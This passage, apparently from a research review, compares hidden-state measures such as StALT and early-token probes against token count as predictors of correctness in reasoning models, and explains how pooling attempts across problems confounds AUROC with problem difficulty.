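The weight w is largest for the layers that change the token's state most. It rises exponentially with the size of the change, so if three layers change the state by 20, 30 and 60, the third receives almost all the weight. Because StALT is an average, it doesn't grow automatically with length. It still depends on the hidden-state norm, since doubling every hidden state doubles every distance.

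The researchers tested how well StALT predicts correctness and compared it with token count, scored so that shorter responses rank higher. The table gives the AUROC for two of their five reasoning models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, token count | Qwen3-8B, StALT | GPT-OSS-20B, token count | GPT-OSS-20B, StALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
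| GPQA Diamond | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| MMLU-Pro, other named subjects | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

StALT predicted correctness slightly better than the token count did on four of the five sets in Qwen3-8B, but worse on all five in GPT-OSS-20B. In Qwen3-4B, it still predicted correctness on MATH-500 among responses of similar length, so it isn't only a substitute for length. But these comparisons all pool responses to different problems, so differences in problem difficulty could contribute to the results.

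Across problems, shorter responses were more often right. Norm totals grow with token count, so a high total would tend to indicate a wrong answer. The relationship could differ among attempts at the same problem, which is the relevant comparison when selecting a response by its norms.

Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement, not its direction. They base this on a version of the measure that uses the cosine similarity between neighbouring states, which ignores length. On GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.19, 0.17 and 0.16 in the three Qwen3 models, far below chance. But an AUROC of 0.16 is as informative as one of 0.84, because reversing the ranking turns one into the other. Cosine similarity falls as states change direction more, so we would expect a reversed ranking if correct responses involve more movement.

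When reversed, the direction-only scores on school arithmetic are 0.81, 0.83 and 0.84, compared with 0.82, 0.84 and 0.81 for StALT. On MATH-500 they are 0.67, 0.64 and 0.64, compared with 0.78, 0.69 and 0.74. Including size may therefore help on harder problems, but direction alone works about as well on school arithmetic.

### When the need for reasoning changes

Furuya and Tanimura also compared settings of Qwen3-4B that should involve different amounts of reasoning. On mathematics problems with whole-number answers, StALT was lowest in the base model, higher in the further-trained model without thinking, and highest with thinking. On GPQA Diamond, however, StALT was highest in the further-trained model without thinking. Turning thinking on lowered it to the base model's level, even though accuracy rose substantially and responses became nearly three times as long.

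The researchers suggest that the longer responses contain more recall of facts, which dilutes the average, but they did not test this by separating recall from reasoning. If the explanation is right, an average can fall even when the total amount of reasoning rises. Otherwise, StALT doesn't measure reasoning on these questions.

In another experiment, the prompt included part or all of a worked solution. When more of the solution was included, the model was right more often and its responses were shorter. StALT fell among both correct and incorrect responses. But average StALT across all responses recovered when the model received the full solution, because correct responses have higher StALT and there were more of them.

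This is some of the better evidence that an internal signal can follow effort instead of correctness, and it shows why the two need separate analysis. But a model that can copy from a solution writes more predictable text, so the fall could reflect lower uncertainty rather than less effort. Testing an equally long prompt that makes the text predictable without solving the problem would help separate these explanations.

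### Comparing attempts at the same problem

The usual way to test a predictor of correctness pools attempts at many problems. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and gets nine right, then makes ten attempts at a hard problem and gets one right. A signal has the value 10 on every attempt at the easy problem and 5 on every attempt at the hard one. It contains no information about individual attempts. The AUROC compares each right attempt with each wrong one:

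| Right attempt | Wrong attempt | Pairs | Credit for the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 81 | 81 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 | 0 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |

The total is 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.90. Counting only the 18 pairs from the same problem gives 9 out of 18, or 0.5. The signal can tell that a problem is hard, but not that an attempt is going well. Bulut gives the general relationship:

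pooled AUROC = λ · (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC between problems)

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. If a study uses one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and a high AUROC by itself provides no evidence about individual attempts.

Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a response is correct, using 192,315 public responses by DeepSeek-R1. The predictor for each response was the model's success rate on its other attempts at the same problem, though there was usually only one. It used nothing from the response itself, yet its AUROC was 0.873. Published predictors based on hidden states typically reach between 0.79 and 0.95.

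The most direct test used 128 mathematics problems with 256 responses each from the R1-distilled Qwen-7B. Bulut trained a probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens, following an earlier study that had reported an AUROC of 0.84, and found a similar pooled AUROC of 0.849. When Bulut applied the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, the average AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed near chance at all ten points tested up to token 512.

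The pooled AUROC also fell to about 0.56 by token 32. Bulut's explanation is that the first few hidden states still contain information about the problem from the prompt, and that this information fades as the model writes.

The probes found some information about individual attempts. A probe designed to ignore differences between problems reached 0.556 at token 32. Separate probes for each problem found a strong signal in three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. In two of these three, the wrong responses were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. Response length is therefore a factor again, but here it reflects a real difference between attempts.

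### The pre-registered test

Using a plan fixed before the outcomes were known, Bulut also tested whether signals from the first 512 tokens improve a prediction that already takes difficulty into account. The baseline used the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, simple statistics of the problem's text and the identity of the model. The full version added 15 measures of output uncertainty and hidden-state behaviour. The two small models had a limit of 16,384 tokens. The final evaluation used 33 responses to 17 problems not used in training.

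The AUROC was 0.83 for the baseline and 0.85 with the added signals. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so Bulut found no detectable gain. For a second outcome, whether the model could usually solve the problem within 4,096 tokens, the added signals lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.78, though this difference was not statistically clear either.

With only 33 responses, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Gemma-4's baseline was already perfect on these problems, so it had no room to improve. The within-problem comparison, with 5,632 responses, is therefore stronger evidence against early signals of success.

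### Why the studies disagree

Different controls explain much of the disagreement. Masoomi and colleagues found a strong early signal of correctness across problems. Bulut did too, but not when making comparisons within each problem. Both results can be true if the signal mostly reflects problem difficulty. Similarly, the link between difficulty and the number of dimensions is strong, but becomes much weaker after correcting for length.

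The timing of the measurement also matters. Bulut's negative results concern the first few hundred tokens, whereas Furuya and Tanimura found the clearest differences near the end of responses, when the model may already have reached an answer or become stuck. Late measurements could contain information about an attempt that early ones lack.

Response selection by norm provides some evidence for this. It chooses among complete attempts at the same question, so its gains can't come from recognising easy questions. Zhang and colleagues' score may therefore contain information about individual attempts, but those attempts still differ in length, wording and confidence. A stricter test would compare the average norms of right and wrong attempts at the same problem that have similar lengths and output entropy.

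Such a test would show whether norms predict correctness, but a model can reason a great deal and still be wrong. To test whether norms measure the amount of reasoning, researchers need an independent estimate of how much a passage has contributed. Bulut's experiments suggest a way to get one. Researchers could cut a response off after 2,000 tokens and have the model continue it many times, for another 1,000 tokens each time. If 75 per cent of the continuations succeed, but only 40 per cent of fresh 3,000-token attempts do, the first 2,000 tokens contributed 35 percentage points more than the same number of tokens in a fresh attempt.

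Continuing outperformed starting again in all nine exactly matched comparisons with Ministral-3, by a median of 31 points. Researchers could calculate this advantage before and after a passage and check whether passages with higher average norms increase it more. A passage that rules out a wrong approach might increase the advantage only slightly, so the estimate would measure useful progress better than effort. But it would be based on what the model can do next rather than on another signal in its hidden states.
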